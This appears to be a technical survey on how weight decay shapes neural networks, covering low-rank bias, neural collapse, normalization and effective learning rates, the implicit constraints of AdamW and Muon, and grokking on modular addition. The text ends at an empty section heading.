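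An ordinary feedforward network has the same limitation as a circuit. To repeat a computation 50 times, it needs 50 copies of the weights in successive layers, and weight decay penalizes every copy. A looped network applies the same layers repeatedly, so each weight counts only once in the penalty.

For looped networks there is a theorem about the ordinary squared norm. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers looped transformers whose memory grows as they run and whose weights are all multiples of a fixed number δ. If θ is the cheapest setting of the weights that computes f, then

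‖θ‖²/δ² ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

Each nonzero weight adds at least δ² to the squared norm, so the left side is at least the number n of nonzero weights. A list of these weights' locations and values describes the network. Each location takes about log₂ n bits, so a small norm implies a short program. Conversely, a network can store any program in the pattern of nonzero entries in a large matrix. It needs more weights to read and run the program, but their share of the total approaches zero as the program gets longer.

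The formula may give far too few nonzero weights for programs of realistic length. For a program of a million bits, it gives about 50,000, but with the matrix size used in the proof, storing the program takes about 375,000, not counting the weights that read it.

The result also requires fixed precision, which prevents a single weight from storing unlimited information in its digits and makes the squared norm behave like a count of nonzero weights. In ordinary training, the possible values are very closely spaced, so weight decay can shrink a weight substantially without making it zero. A network trained for a realistic time may therefore be far from the sparse solutions in the proof.

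Musat's theorem is only about the global minimum and does not cover training. It also does not imply that networks with small random weights tend to compute short programs. Consider larger and larger looped networks whose weights are drawn independently from the same distribution, with the expected number of nonzero weights approaching a limit. Musat shows that if the limit is infinite, almost none of these networks have a small norm, and if it is finite, almost none ever produce an output.

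### The architecture as a programming language

Description length depends on the language used. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any preference among functions can count as a preference for short descriptions in some language, because one can design a language that gives the preferred functions the shortest descriptions. The choice of language changes K(f) by at most a constant, but on finite data that constant can determine which function is simpler.

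The architecture has a similar role for weight decay. Musat cites a proof by Mingard and colleagues that in a class of two-layer networks with three-valued weights, the complexity of a function corresponds to the length of its shortest formula written as an OR of ANDs. In this form, the parity of 20 bits needs 524,288 ANDs, although a circuit can compute it with 19 XOR gates.

Language models are somewhere between circuits and programs. A single pass through an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers. But when a model writes out intermediate steps, it takes its own output as input and applies the same weights again for every word. Ebtekar and colleagues regard this as a move toward networks that can run any program.

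One could also penalize description length directly. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that transformers have training objectives whose minimum compresses any data set as well as possible, up to an additive constant, as the available resources grow. These objectives are hard to minimize. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) finds that, around a network that solves its task perfectly, the squared-weight penalty varies smoothly, but a penalty on description length is too irregular for gradient methods.

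In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to multiply long sequences of group elements (such as rearrangements of a few objects). Ordinary transformers learned to combine the elements in parallel, but transformers whose layers shared weights worked through the sequence in order, a few positions per loop. This is evidence that sharing weights affects which algorithm a network learns, but it doesn't show that the weight norm is the reason.

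*LoopMTP* (2026) reports that varying only the strength of weight decay changed the accuracy of looped language models on grade-school math problems by up to 53% in relative terms. It suggests that weight decay makes optimization easier and keeps the network stable when the same layers run many times. This explanation could be true even if weight decay did not favor short programs.

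## Low rank in networks trained with weight decay

For deep networks, the representation cost predicts that weight decay favors low rank. The theory of deep ReLU networks concerns the rank of the function, but most tests on trained networks measure the rank of the weight matrices, and the two can differ. In a fully connected network, a single weight matrix of rank k limits the function's bottleneck rank to k, because the later layers receive only k independent numbers. But a low bottleneck rank doesn't imply low-rank weight matrices, since a function with one output has bottleneck rank at most one even if every hidden matrix has full rank. In a network with skip connections, a low-rank matrix doesn't limit the function's rank, because information can pass around the layer.

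### How SGD with weight decay lowers the rank

Weight decay can lower the rank of a weight matrix even if training never finds a function with a low representation cost. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022) derive this in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization* from how SGD builds up the weights. In a fully connected layer, the loss gradient from one training example has rank one, because it is a column of numbers (how the loss responds to each of the layer's outputs) times a row of numbers (the layer's inputs). A step on a minibatch of B randomly chosen examples therefore adds a matrix of rank at most B.

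The same step multiplies the existing weights by 1 − 2ηλ, where η is the step size and the penalty is λ times the sum of squared weights. After n steps,

W_new = (1 − 2ηλ)^n · W_old + (a matrix of rank at most nB).

The first term shrinks exponentially as n grows, so W is always close to a sum of recent updates. Suppose the norm of W has settled and we allow an error of ε relative to that norm. Then about ln(2/ε)/(2ηλ) recent steps are enough, and W is within the allowed error of a matrix whose rank is at most

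m · B · ln(2/ε) / (2ηλ).

Here m is 1 for a fully connected layer. For a convolutional layer, m is the number of image patches the layer applies its filters to. The bound is proportional to the batch size and inversely proportional to the step size and the strength of the decay.

The bound on rank is usually very loose. For a layer with 10,000 units, Galanti and colleagues chose a batch size of 6, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.008, which gives a rank of at most about 7,100 at ε = 0.3. With a batch size of 128, a weight decay of 0.0005 and the same learning rate and ε, the bound would be about 2.4 million, far above the largest rank the matrix could have.

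The direction of each effect matches what happens in training. Galanti and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a data set of small photographs. They divided each weight matrix by its norm and counted the singular values above 0.001. The average count fell with smaller batches, larger steps and stronger decay. Without decay, batch size made little difference. They found the same pattern in fully connected networks and a small vision transformer. Among networks that fit the training data perfectly, those trained with smaller batches also had better test accuracy. But batch size affects more than rank, and Galanti and colleagues describe low rank's effect on generalization as marginal.

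Under a much stronger assumption, the rank falls to one. Chen, Yi and Yang (2024), in *Towards Better Generalization*, consider a ReLU network with one hidden layer and assume that the gradient, including the decay term, is zero on every possible minibatch. Swapping one example in a batch for another then can't change the gradient, so every example must have the same gradient, which has to be zero. Each example's loss gradient, which has rank one, therefore cancels the decay term, so the hidden weight matrix also has rank one. If the minibatch gradients are only close to zero, the matrix is close to rank one, but the bound on its distance is loose. The distance is at most 2B/λ times the largest minibatch gradient, where B is the batch size and the penalty is λ/2 times the squared weights. For a batch of 32 and a decay of 0.001, that factor is 64,000.

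The representation cost doesn't depend on the batch size, so it can't explain why smaller batches lower the rank. Galanti and colleagues' mechanism is also incomplete, because their bound is the same whatever the data. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, finds that networks trained on random labels end up with much higher rank than networks trained on the true labels. We would expect this if the rank of the weights partly reflects how complex a function the data require.

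Yunis found that effective rank, which is low when a few singular values are much larger than the rest, generally fell during training in image classifiers, image generators, speech recognizers and language models. Weight decay made it fall further. But neighboring layers were much less closely aligned than the theory of deep linear networks predicts, so that theory doesn't fully describe these networks.

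### Attention layers as products of two matrices

Language models contain a place where the linear theory applies more directly. A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, and its attention layers move information between tokens. To decide how much token j should draw on token i, each attention head computes a score

x_iᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q x_j,

where W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices. There is no nonlinearity between the two matrices, so the score depends only on their product. The same is true of the value matrix and the output projection, which determine what information the head passes on. As in a two-layer linear network, the smallest penalty for a given product is its nuclear norm.

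A simple case shows why this lowers the rank. Suppose a model has to learn a matrix with singular value s in some direction, and it currently has a in that direction. If the model is a product of two matrices, it minimizes

½(s − a)² + λa,

so a = s − λ when s is above λ, and a = 0 otherwise. If the model is a single matrix, the penalty is ½λa² and the minimum is a = s/(1 + λ), which is never zero. For singular values of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 and λ = 0.4, the product keeps three of the five, at 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The single matrix shrinks all five by the same factor and still has rank five.

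*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) shows that this matters even if training stops early, as it usually does for language models. The paper proves that under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the penalty on the two matrices approaches the nuclear norm of their product exponentially fast, as long as the weights stay bounded. In the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the two quantities were almost equal in every attention head. This is evidence that weight decay acts on these products as a nuclear norm penalty, but not that the penalty was strong enough to make their rank low.

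Kobayashi and colleagues trained language models with 125 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, varying the weight decay of the attention layers separately from that of the other layers. They measured pseudo-rank, the fraction of a matrix's singular values needed to make up 95% of their sum. The pseudo-rank of both matrix products fell substantially as the attention decay increased, and a common setting of 0.1 already reduced it noticeably.

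Some of this reduction seems to help, and more of it hurts slightly. The models' perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) was as follows when the other layers had a decay of 0.25:

| Decay in attention layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.63 |
| 0.01 | 11.65 |
| 0.025 | 11.62 |
| 0.1 | 11.52 |
| 0.25 | 11.58 |

Kobayashi and colleagues warn that low-rank attention can damage language models, but the damage here is small. Even the strongest attention decay gave slightly better results than no attention decay. Decay in the other layers mattered more. Raising it from 0 to 0.25, with attention decay at 0.1, lowered perplexity from 11.92 to 11.52.

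### Larger language models and fine-tuning

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) studies larger models and how well they learn new tasks after pretraining, which the paper calls plasticity. Han and colleagues pretrained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models with different amounts of weight decay and then fine-tuned them. They pretrained most of the models on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the amount that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget, and one group on 140. The decay ranged from 0 to 10 for the two smallest Llama-2 models and from 0 to 1 for the others. The fine-tuning covered six tasks that require step-by-step reasoning, five on language and common sense, and one on refusing harmful requests.

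The usual decay for language models is 0.1. More than that gave better results after fine-tuning in every group. On the reasoning tasks, the best of the values tried were:

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best decay for pretraining loss | Best decay after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
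| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

A model that is worse after pretraining can therefore be better after fine-tuning. In the 140-token group, raising the decay from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the pretraining loss from 2.61 to 2.71 and lowered accuracy on five standard benchmarks from 61% to 56%. But after fine-tuning on the reasoning tasks, the model with decay 1.0 did noticeably better than the one with 0.1. The advantage of high pretraining decay persisted across 216 fine-tuned OLMo-2 models, for which Han and colleagues varied the step size, batch size and decay used in fine-tuning.

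Stronger decay also lowered the rank of the attention products, but unevenly. In the OLMo-2 models with 20 tokens per parameter, a decay of 1.0 roughly halved the pseudo-rank of the query-key product, while the value-projection product stayed close to full rank. Full rank here is 128, the number of dimensions in each OLMo-2 head, even though the products are 2,048 × 2,048 matrices. In the Llama-2 models, the rank of the value-projection product barely changed up to a decay of 1.0 and collapsed beyond it, along with performance.

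At the default decay of 0.1, both products were nearly full rank, unlike in Kobayashi and colleagues' smaller models. Decay may have had too little time to act. Each step shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the step size times the decay. Over the roughly 14,000 steps of the OLMo-2 run with 20 tokens per parameter, this shrinks the starting weights by only about a quarter at a decay of 0.1, but by about 96% at 1.0. The rank at decay 0.1 was also lower in the longer run with 140 tokens per parameter. But time can't be the whole explanation, because the released OLMo-2 model trained for much longer and is nearly full rank too. Han and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how the step size changes during training.

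It is unclear whether low rank is what makes the models easier to fine-tune. Han and colleagues varied only the decay, so the decay did cause the improvement, but it also had other effects. Linear classifiers could predict a text's sentiment and topic more accurately from the models' internal representations, and the gap between training and validation loss shrank. Han and colleagues stress that the evidence linking these changes to easier fine-tuning is correlational. A lower-rank query-key product also doesn't mean that the model computes a low-rank function, since it restricts only how one head distributes its attention, and the skip connections carry every token's full representation past the layer.

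### Neural collapse in classifiers

The representations inside trained networks give evidence about the function itself. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described a pattern in classifiers that they called neural collapse. Late in training, the last hidden layer gives all training examples of a class nearly the same representation, and the class averages are equally long and equally far apart. Later experiments showed similar patterns in earlier layers, known as deep neural collapse. In the version without biases, the K class averages are at right angles to one another, so they span K dimensions.

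Most proofs about neural collapse use a simplified model that replaces the network's early layers with features that training can choose freely, subject to a penalty on their squared size. In this model, full collapse minimizes the penalized loss if there are only two classes or only two layers after the free features. But Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, prove that a solution of lower rank has a lower penalized loss than full collapse when there are three layers and at least ten classes, or four or more layers and at least six classes.

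For ten classes, their construction uses five numbers. There are ten ways to choose two of the five, so each class gets its own pair. The middle layers represent a class by making its two numbers 1 and the other three 0 (apart from a common scale), so these layers need rank five, whereas full collapse needs rank ten. The last hidden layer has one unit for each pair, which adds the three numbers outside its pair and subtracts the two inside it. The result is

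- −2 if the unit's pair belongs to the input's class,
- 0 if the two pairs share one number, and
- 2 if they share none.

The ReLU then turns −2 into 0, which raises the rank from five to ten. The lists of outputs for the ten classes are now linearly independent, so the final layer can give each class its own label. With r numbers, this construction can handle r(r − 1)/2 classes, so 45 numbers are enough for 990 classes. Its advantage over full collapse grows with the number of classes if there are at least four layers.

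It remains optimal for all examples of a class to share one representation in the last hidden layer. Low rank conflicts only with the part of collapse that puts different classes at right angles to each other.

In experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, Súkeník and colleagues found that gradient descent also reaches solutions of very low rank, especially with strong decay, large steps and narrow layers. This is evidence that the function itself has low rank, because the fully connected layers at the end of these networks have no path around a low-rank layer. With weak decay, small steps or wide layers, training often reached full collapse instead, even though its penalized loss was higher than that of the low-rank solutions. Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, extend the result to cross-entropy loss and propose that collapse is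 still common because collapsed solutions are more prevalent in the loss landscape than other points where training could settle.

The architecture also matters. In 2025, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli proved that neural collapse is globally optimal in deep regularized ResNets and transformers, which have skip connections.

Collapsed representations in turn force the weights to have low rank. When training has settled, the loss gradient for each weight matrix must cancel the decay, so the matrix is proportional to that gradient. If the examples in each of the K classes share one representation at some layer, the gradient for every later layer is a sum of K rank-one matrices, so the weight matrices of those layers have rank at most K. *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias* (Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues, 2024) extends this to approximate collapse, proving that a layer's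 distance from rank K is at most a constant times the variation within classes in an earlier layer, divided by the decay strength λ. Unlike Galanti and colleagues' bound, this one doesn't depend on the batch size, and it holds wherever the loss gradient and the decay cancel, not only at a global minimum.

### Collapse when the targets are numbers

When a network predicts quantities instead of classes, there are no class averages to compare. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, therefore call a layer collapsed if it contains information only about the targets. Its representations then vary in the same way as the targets and have the same number of important dimensions, and its weights respond to those dimensions. A linear function of its representations also predicts the targets about as well as the whole network does. Rangamani and Unal found several such layers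 near the output of networks trained to control simulated robots, steer a simulated car and estimate people's ages from photographs.

They also tested targets with fewer underlying dimensions than outputs. In one data set, the targets are four running times of the same program on a graphics processor, which rise and fall together. The collapsed layers' representations were approximately one-dimensional. In a synthetic task with ten outputs generated from two underlying dimensions, they were two-dimensional. So these networks learned representations of the true rank, as Jacot's did on synthetic tasks. But the targets themselves were low-rank, so any accurate fit must have low-rank outputs. The experiments therefore don't show that weight decay would favor a low-rank function over a higher-rank one that fits equally well.

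On the driving task, ResNet-18 fit the data well whether or not its weight matrices had low rank. With a decay of 0.005, its layers collapsed and its weight matrices had low rank. With a decay of 0.0005 or less, including none, its training and test losses were also low, but the layers didn't collapse and the weights had higher rank. On a synthetic task, too much decay collapsed the layers but made predictions worse on both training and test data.

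## When weight decay does not act as a norm penalty

The representation cost R describes training that minimizes the loss plus a multiple of the sum of the squared weights. Large models are rarely trained this way. They contain normalization layers and use optimizers other than gradient descent, and language models train on most of their text only once.

### Normalization removes the scale

A normalization layer rescales the numbers passing through it to a standard size. Batch normalization does this separately for each unit, using the mean and standard deviation of its values over a batch of examples. Layer normalization uses all the units of a layer on a single example. If such a layer directly follows a weight matrix, doubling the weights doubles both the outputs and their standard deviation, so the normalized values stay the same. The loss then doesn't depend on the scale of these weights:

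Loss(αw) = Loss(w) for every α > 0.

Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, concluded that weight decay can't make the function of a network with normalization layers simpler. The weights before a normalization layer can be made arbitrarily small without changing the function, so their penalty can approach zero for every function. R therefore no longer ranks functions by what these weights compute.

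The scale still affects training. Differentiating both sides of the equation with respect to w shows that the gradient at αw is 1/α times the gradient at w. Halving the length of the weights therefore doubles the gradient, so a step of gradient descent changes their direction four times as much. The effective learning rate is η/‖w‖², where η is the step size, and weight decay raises it by shrinking the weights. The Adam optimizer's steps have roughly the same size regardless of the gradient's size, so its effective learning rate is η/‖w‖.

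Differentiating with respect to α instead shows that the gradient is always at right angles to w. By Pythagoras' theorem, every gradient step therefore makes the weights longer, while decay makes them shorter. Suppose each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ (the usual convention for optimizers), and let G be the length of the gradient when ‖w‖ = 1. One step then changes the squared length from ‖w‖² to

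(1 − ηλ)²‖w‖² + η²G²/‖w‖².

For small ηλ, growth and shrinkage cancel when ‖w‖⁴ = ηG²/(2λ). At that length, each step rotates the weights by an angle of about

ηG/‖w‖² = √(2ηλ),

which doesn't depend on the gradient at all. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, it is 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees. Quadrupling λ doubles the angle and makes the weights about 30% shorter, but rules out no function. (Van Laarhoven's paper ends with √(η/λ) for the effective learning rate, but its own algebra leads to √(ηλ), in agreement with *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019).)

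Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, derived this balance for several optimizers and tested whether the rotation alone accounts for the benefits of decay. They kept the length of each neuron's weight vector fixed and rotated it by the predicted angle at each step:

| Task | With decay | Without decay | Fixed length, set rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 (accuracy) | 92.2% | 91.1% | 92.4% |
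| ImageNet, small vision transformer (accuracy) | 72.1% | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| Web text, GPT-2 (loss) | 3.18 | 3.21 | 3.18 |

The ImageNet figure required some retuning (it was 71.3% before). Since the lengths never changed, a preference for small norms can't explain these gains. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, had already identified a higher effective learning rate as one way decay improves generalization. Another was reducing the output's sensitivity to the input, which is a property of the function.

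### AdamW bounds the largest weight

Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. If we add the squared-norm penalty to the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient too, so weights with large gradients decay less. AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models, instead shrinks all weights by the same factor, separately from the gradient step, so it doesn't minimize the loss plus the squared norm.

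To see what it does minimize, simplify Adam's step to the sign of the slope:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η · sign(slope of the loss in w).

A weight stops moving when λw = −sign(slope), so it must equal 1/λ or −1/λ unless its slope is zero. These are the first-order conditions for minimizing the loss when no weight may exceed 1/λ in size. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved that whenever AdamW converges, it converges to a KKT point of this problem. Their theorem assumes that every step uses the whole data set, that the step sizes never increase and have an infinite sum, and that AdamW averages the squared gradients over at least as long a period as the gradients themselves.

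Under a constraint on the largest weight, a function is simple if it needs no large weight. In a single linear layer, the functions of four inputs with coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, ½) have the same squared norm, but the largest weight is 1 for the first and ½ for the second. The constraint therefore favors spreading a computation over many weights. Extra width makes this easier. One neuron needs weights of 4 to compute 16 · max(0, x), whereas 100 identical neurons need weights of only 0.4, since 100 · 0.4 · 0.4 = 16. In a wide enough network, almost any function can satisfy the constraint, so it does not favor one function over another that fits equally well.

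In practice the weights may never get near the bound. Xie and Li trained a small two-layer transformer using gradients from the whole data set, with λ = 1 and λ = 2. The largest weight ended up within the bound when Adam averaged gradients and squared gradients over similar periods, but not with the default settings. They also doubt that weights reach the bound when the gradients are very noisy. According to Kosson and colleagues' formula, the typical weight under AdamW settles at about √(η/(2λ)) if noise dominates. With η = 0.0006 and λ = 0.1, that is 0.055, while the bound is 10.

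### Muon bounds the largest singular value

Muon, a newer optimizer for language models, treats each weight matrix as a whole. It averages recent gradients, writes the result as UΣVᵀ, and sets all the nonzero singular values to 1 before taking the step. No step can then add more than η to the largest singular value of the weights, while decay removes a fraction ηλ of it. Any excess over 1/λ therefore shrinks by at least a factor of 1 − ηλ per step. Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, proved that, under suitable conditions on the step sizes and the noise, Muon with decay converges to a KKT point of the problem

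minimize the loss, with every singular value of the matrix at most 1/λ.

According to *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026), Sfyraki and Wang derived the same constraint by showing that Muon with decay is a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which moves toward an extreme point of the allowed set at each step.

This constraint doesn't favor low rank. If L matrices each have singular values of at most c, the singular values of their product are at most c^L, and splitting the product evenly among the layers attains this limit. The smallest c that allows a linear network to compute A is therefore σ₁^(1/L), where σ₁ is the largest singular value of A. The other singular values can be anything up to σ₁. In the two-by-two completion problem with known diagonal entries of 1, the rank-two completion with x = 0 needs c = 1 at every depth. The rank-one completions have σ₁ = 2 and need c = 1.19 with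 four layers. A penalty on squared weights favors the rank-one completions at that depth, so changing the optimizer reverses the preference.

At a KKT point of Muon's problem, every direction in which the loss still has a slope has a singular value of exactly 1/λ. If there are many such directions, the matrix has many equal singular values, which is the opposite of low rank. Chen and colleagues confirmed the 1/λ bound with λ = 2 and λ = 4 on image classifiers and on language models with up to 300 million parameters. But much weaker decay is also common. In *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025), λ is at most 0.2, so the bound is 5 or more. Decay can still matter when the singular values are well below the bound, because it slows the growth of the weights. *Muown* (Lion, Hübler and colleagues, 2026) reports that without decay, the largest singular values drift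 upward under Muon, mainly because the rows of the matrices get longer.

### Training on each text once

When a language model sees each text only once, its training loss already measures performance on unseen text, so a norm penalty has little overfitting to prevent. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters this way and found almost no gap between training and validation loss, even without weight decay. Yet weight decay lowered the final training loss, whereas a penalty that trades fit for smaller weights would be expected to raise it.

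D'Angelo and colleagues traced the improvement to the effective learning rate, η/‖w‖. Without decay the weights keep growing, so η/‖w‖ falls faster than the planned step sizes. When they trained without decay but adjusted η so that η/‖w‖ matched that of a run with decay, the two loss curves coincided.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, repeated this kind of test for several optimizers and for models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters. In 26 comparisons, runs with different step sizes and norms but the same ratio of step size to norm differed in loss by less than 0.005 on average. Changing only the random seed changed the loss by more than 0.01.

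One of their experiments separates the effect of the norm from that of the effective learning rate. For most of training, they matched the weight norm to that of a run with decay, and then they made the weights grow faster than decay would allow. The final loss was lower than with decay alone, even though the weights were larger. Their explanation is that a high effective learning rate speeds up learning but adds noise, which hides the progress until the rate falls. This would also explain why runs with decay often have a higher loss at first and overtake runs without it only late in training.

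It is unclear why the match is so close, because transformers aren't exactly scale-invariant. Liu and colleagues made their model more scale-invariant by fixing the adjustable gains in its normalization layers, but the mismatch grew from 0.005 to 0.018. They limit their claim to the loss, and two models with the same loss can still compute different functions. In Han and colleagues' experiments, for example, models pretrained with strong decay did better after fine-tuning even when the decay had made their pretraining loss worse.

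### When the data repeat

With many passes over the data, models can overfit, and weight decay is more useful. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares ordinary language models with diffusion models, which generate text by gradually filling in masked words. Both have 1 billion parameters. With one pass over 96 billion tokens, neither benefited from decay, and both learned faster without it. With 96 passes over 1 billion tokens, the diffusion models handled the repetition well, but decay still improved their final results on every metric. This fits the idea that decay reduces overfitting, but it doesn't show that it does so by favoring small norms.

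An experiment by D'Angelo and colleagues suggests that the norm of the weights doesn't fully explain how weight decay affects test error. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for many passes with the same decay and different initial step sizes, then reduced the step size to the same small value. The networks ended with the same training loss and the same norm, hence the same penalized loss, but those that had started with large steps had lower test error. They conjecture that decay keeps the training loss from falling to zero too early, so that gradient noise persists and steers training toward networks whose outputs are less sensitive to small changes in the weights. The experiment is weaker evidence about networks without normalization, because most of a ResNet's weights come before normalization layers, where their norm doesn't affect the function.

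### Training stability

Decay can also keep training from diverging. Most language models train in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. D'Angelo and colleagues trained GPT-2 in this format on longer texts with a step size of 0.001. Without decay, training diverged late for all three random seeds. Runs with decay stayed stable, as did a run without decay in the more precise float32 format. A smaller step size also prevented the divergence, but slowed learning.

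*Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (Saether, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) studied the curvature of the loss in small image networks trained by gradient descent on the whole data set. Curvature tends to rise during training until it reaches the stability limit of about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Weight decay slowed this rise and, in convolutional networks, damped the oscillations that followed. In fully connected networks, strong enough decay made the curvature settle well below the expected level, for example at about 80 instead of 100. But the loss still went up and down from step to step, so training was still unstable despite the lower curvature. Nobody has shown that the same mechanism operates in language models.

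### What carries over to a transformer

In most current transformers, each token's representation is a running sum. Every layer reads a normalized copy of the sum and adds its output to the sum. Suppose we multiply the token embeddings (the initial representations) and all the matrices that write to the sum by the same α. The sum becomes α times as large, and the normalization layers remove the factor. The predictions don't change if there is also a normalization layer before the output layer, the output layer doesn't share its weights with the embeddings, and the writing matrices have no biases. We can then make α as small as we like, so the penalty on these weights can approach zero for any function.

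| Weights | Does their scale affect the function? | What remains of the squared-norm theory |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key matrices | Yes, unless the model normalizes queries and keys | Nuclear norm of their product; nothing if the model normalizes them |
| Value and output matrices in attention | Only relative to the other writing matrices | Nuclear norm, as the cheapest way to build a given product |
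| Feedforward matrices | Partly | The ReLU formulas are at best approximate, because most models use smooth activations |
| Embeddings | Only relative to the writing matrices | No direct penalty on the function |
| Output layer | Yes | An ordinary squared penalty, which discourages overconfident predictions |

The last column assumes a squared penalty, which AdamW and Muon don't minimize. There is some evidence that the nuclear norm relation still holds for AdamW, since Kobayashi and colleagues found that every attention head of Llama 2 satisfied it almost exactly. But this relation only gives the penalty for a given matrix product. It doesn't guarantee a preference for low rank at the global minimum, because the products of the value and output matrices can shrink together with the embeddings without worsening the fit.

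Galanti and colleagues' argument about rank still holds under normalization, because it requires only that decay erases old updates and that each update has low rank. Adam and Muon may not meet the second requirement. Adam rescales every entry of the gradient separately, which generally raises the rank, and Muon makes weak directions of the gradient as large as strong ones.

The theorems on bending, index rank and bottleneck rank don't apply directly to modern language models, because they assume ReLU or linear layers without normalization and a solution that minimizes the loss plus the squared norm. The result on the nuclear norm of the attention products is the most likely to carry over, but mainly in models that don't normalize queries and keys, and when weight decay is strong enough to take effect during training.

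## Grokking: when the general algorithm is cheaper than memorizing

On small arithmetic tasks, researchers can work out which algorithm a network uses and how large a weight norm it needs, which is hard to do in a large language model. In 2021, Alethea Power and colleagues found that networks trained on such tasks can reach perfect training accuracy while their test accuracy is no better than chance, then jump to near-perfect test accuracy after much more training. They called this grokking. One explanation is that the network first memorizes the answers, and weight decay then replaces them with a general algorithm that needs a smaller norm.

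### Addition on a clock

The standard task is modular addition. Given two whole numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1, the network must find the remainder of a + b after division by p. On a clock, for example, p = 12 and 9 + 5 = 2. Many experiments use p = 113, which gives 113² = 12,769 possible questions. The network trains on a random part of them and is tested on the rest. It outputs one number, called a logit, for each possible answer, and its prediction is the answer with the largest logit.

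In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm that a one-layer transformer learns. It places the numbers around a circle and adds them by combining rotations. For a whole number k, the frequency, let ω = 2πk/p. The network then

1. turns a into cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), and does the same for b,
2. combines them with the identity cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb) and the matching one for the sine, and
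3. gives each answer c the logit cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is right and less than 1 otherwise.

With a single frequency and p = 113, the right answer has a logit of 1 and the closest wrong answers have a logit of 0.9985. Because this gap is so small, the network adds up the logits from several frequencies. If it used all 56 distinct frequencies equally, the right answer would have a logit of 56 and every wrong answer would have a logit of −0.5.

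### Circuit efficiency

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) treat the network as a mixture of two circuits, one that memorizes and one that runs the general algorithm. Both fit the training data. The cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the correct logits grow, which favors larger weights, while weight decay shrinks them. A circuit is more efficient if it produces larger logits with the same weight norm, so shifting norm from the less efficient circuit to the more efficient one lowers the penalized loss.

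According to Varma and colleagues, three conditions are sufficient for grokking:

- Of two circuits that fit the training data, only one gives the right answers on the test.
- That circuit is the more efficient one.
- The network learns it more slowly.

They tested this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, where training adjusts only the strength w of each table. The norm needed for strength w is P · w^(1/κ), with P = 1 for the general table, P = 2 for the memorizing one, and κ = 1.2. If the squared norms add up, the total norm for a given training logit is smallest when the general table is 4^1.5 = 8 times as strong as the memorizing one. In the simulation, the test loss fell after a delay. It stayed high when the general table was the less efficient one, and fell without delay when both tables learned equally fast.

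### The critical dataset size

The general circuit isn't necessarily more efficient than a memorizing one. Varma and colleagues argue that which is more efficient depends on the number of training examples. The general circuit already gets a new example right, so it needs no extra norm, while a memorizing circuit usually gets it wrong and needs extra norm to store the answer. Memorizing should therefore need less norm than the general circuit for very small datasets and more for large ones. They call the size at which the two are equally efficient the critical dataset size. It shouldn't depend on the strength of weight decay, because it depends only on which circuit needs less norm for the same logits.

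An example in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (Harwani, 2026) lets us calculate such a crossover. The inputs are lists of ten numbers, each 1 or −1, and the right output is the product of the first two. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can memorize each training example with its own neuron, which adds 92 to the squared norm, including the bias. Another network has 64 neurons, one for each pattern of the first six inputs. It is right on every input, and its squared norm is 2,048 however many training examples there are, so it has the smaller norm once there are at least 23. A network that uses only the first two inputs has a squared norm of 16. Harwani's theorem compares these particular constructions, so it doesn't rule out memorizing with a smaller norm.

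### Random labels, ungrokking and semi-grokking

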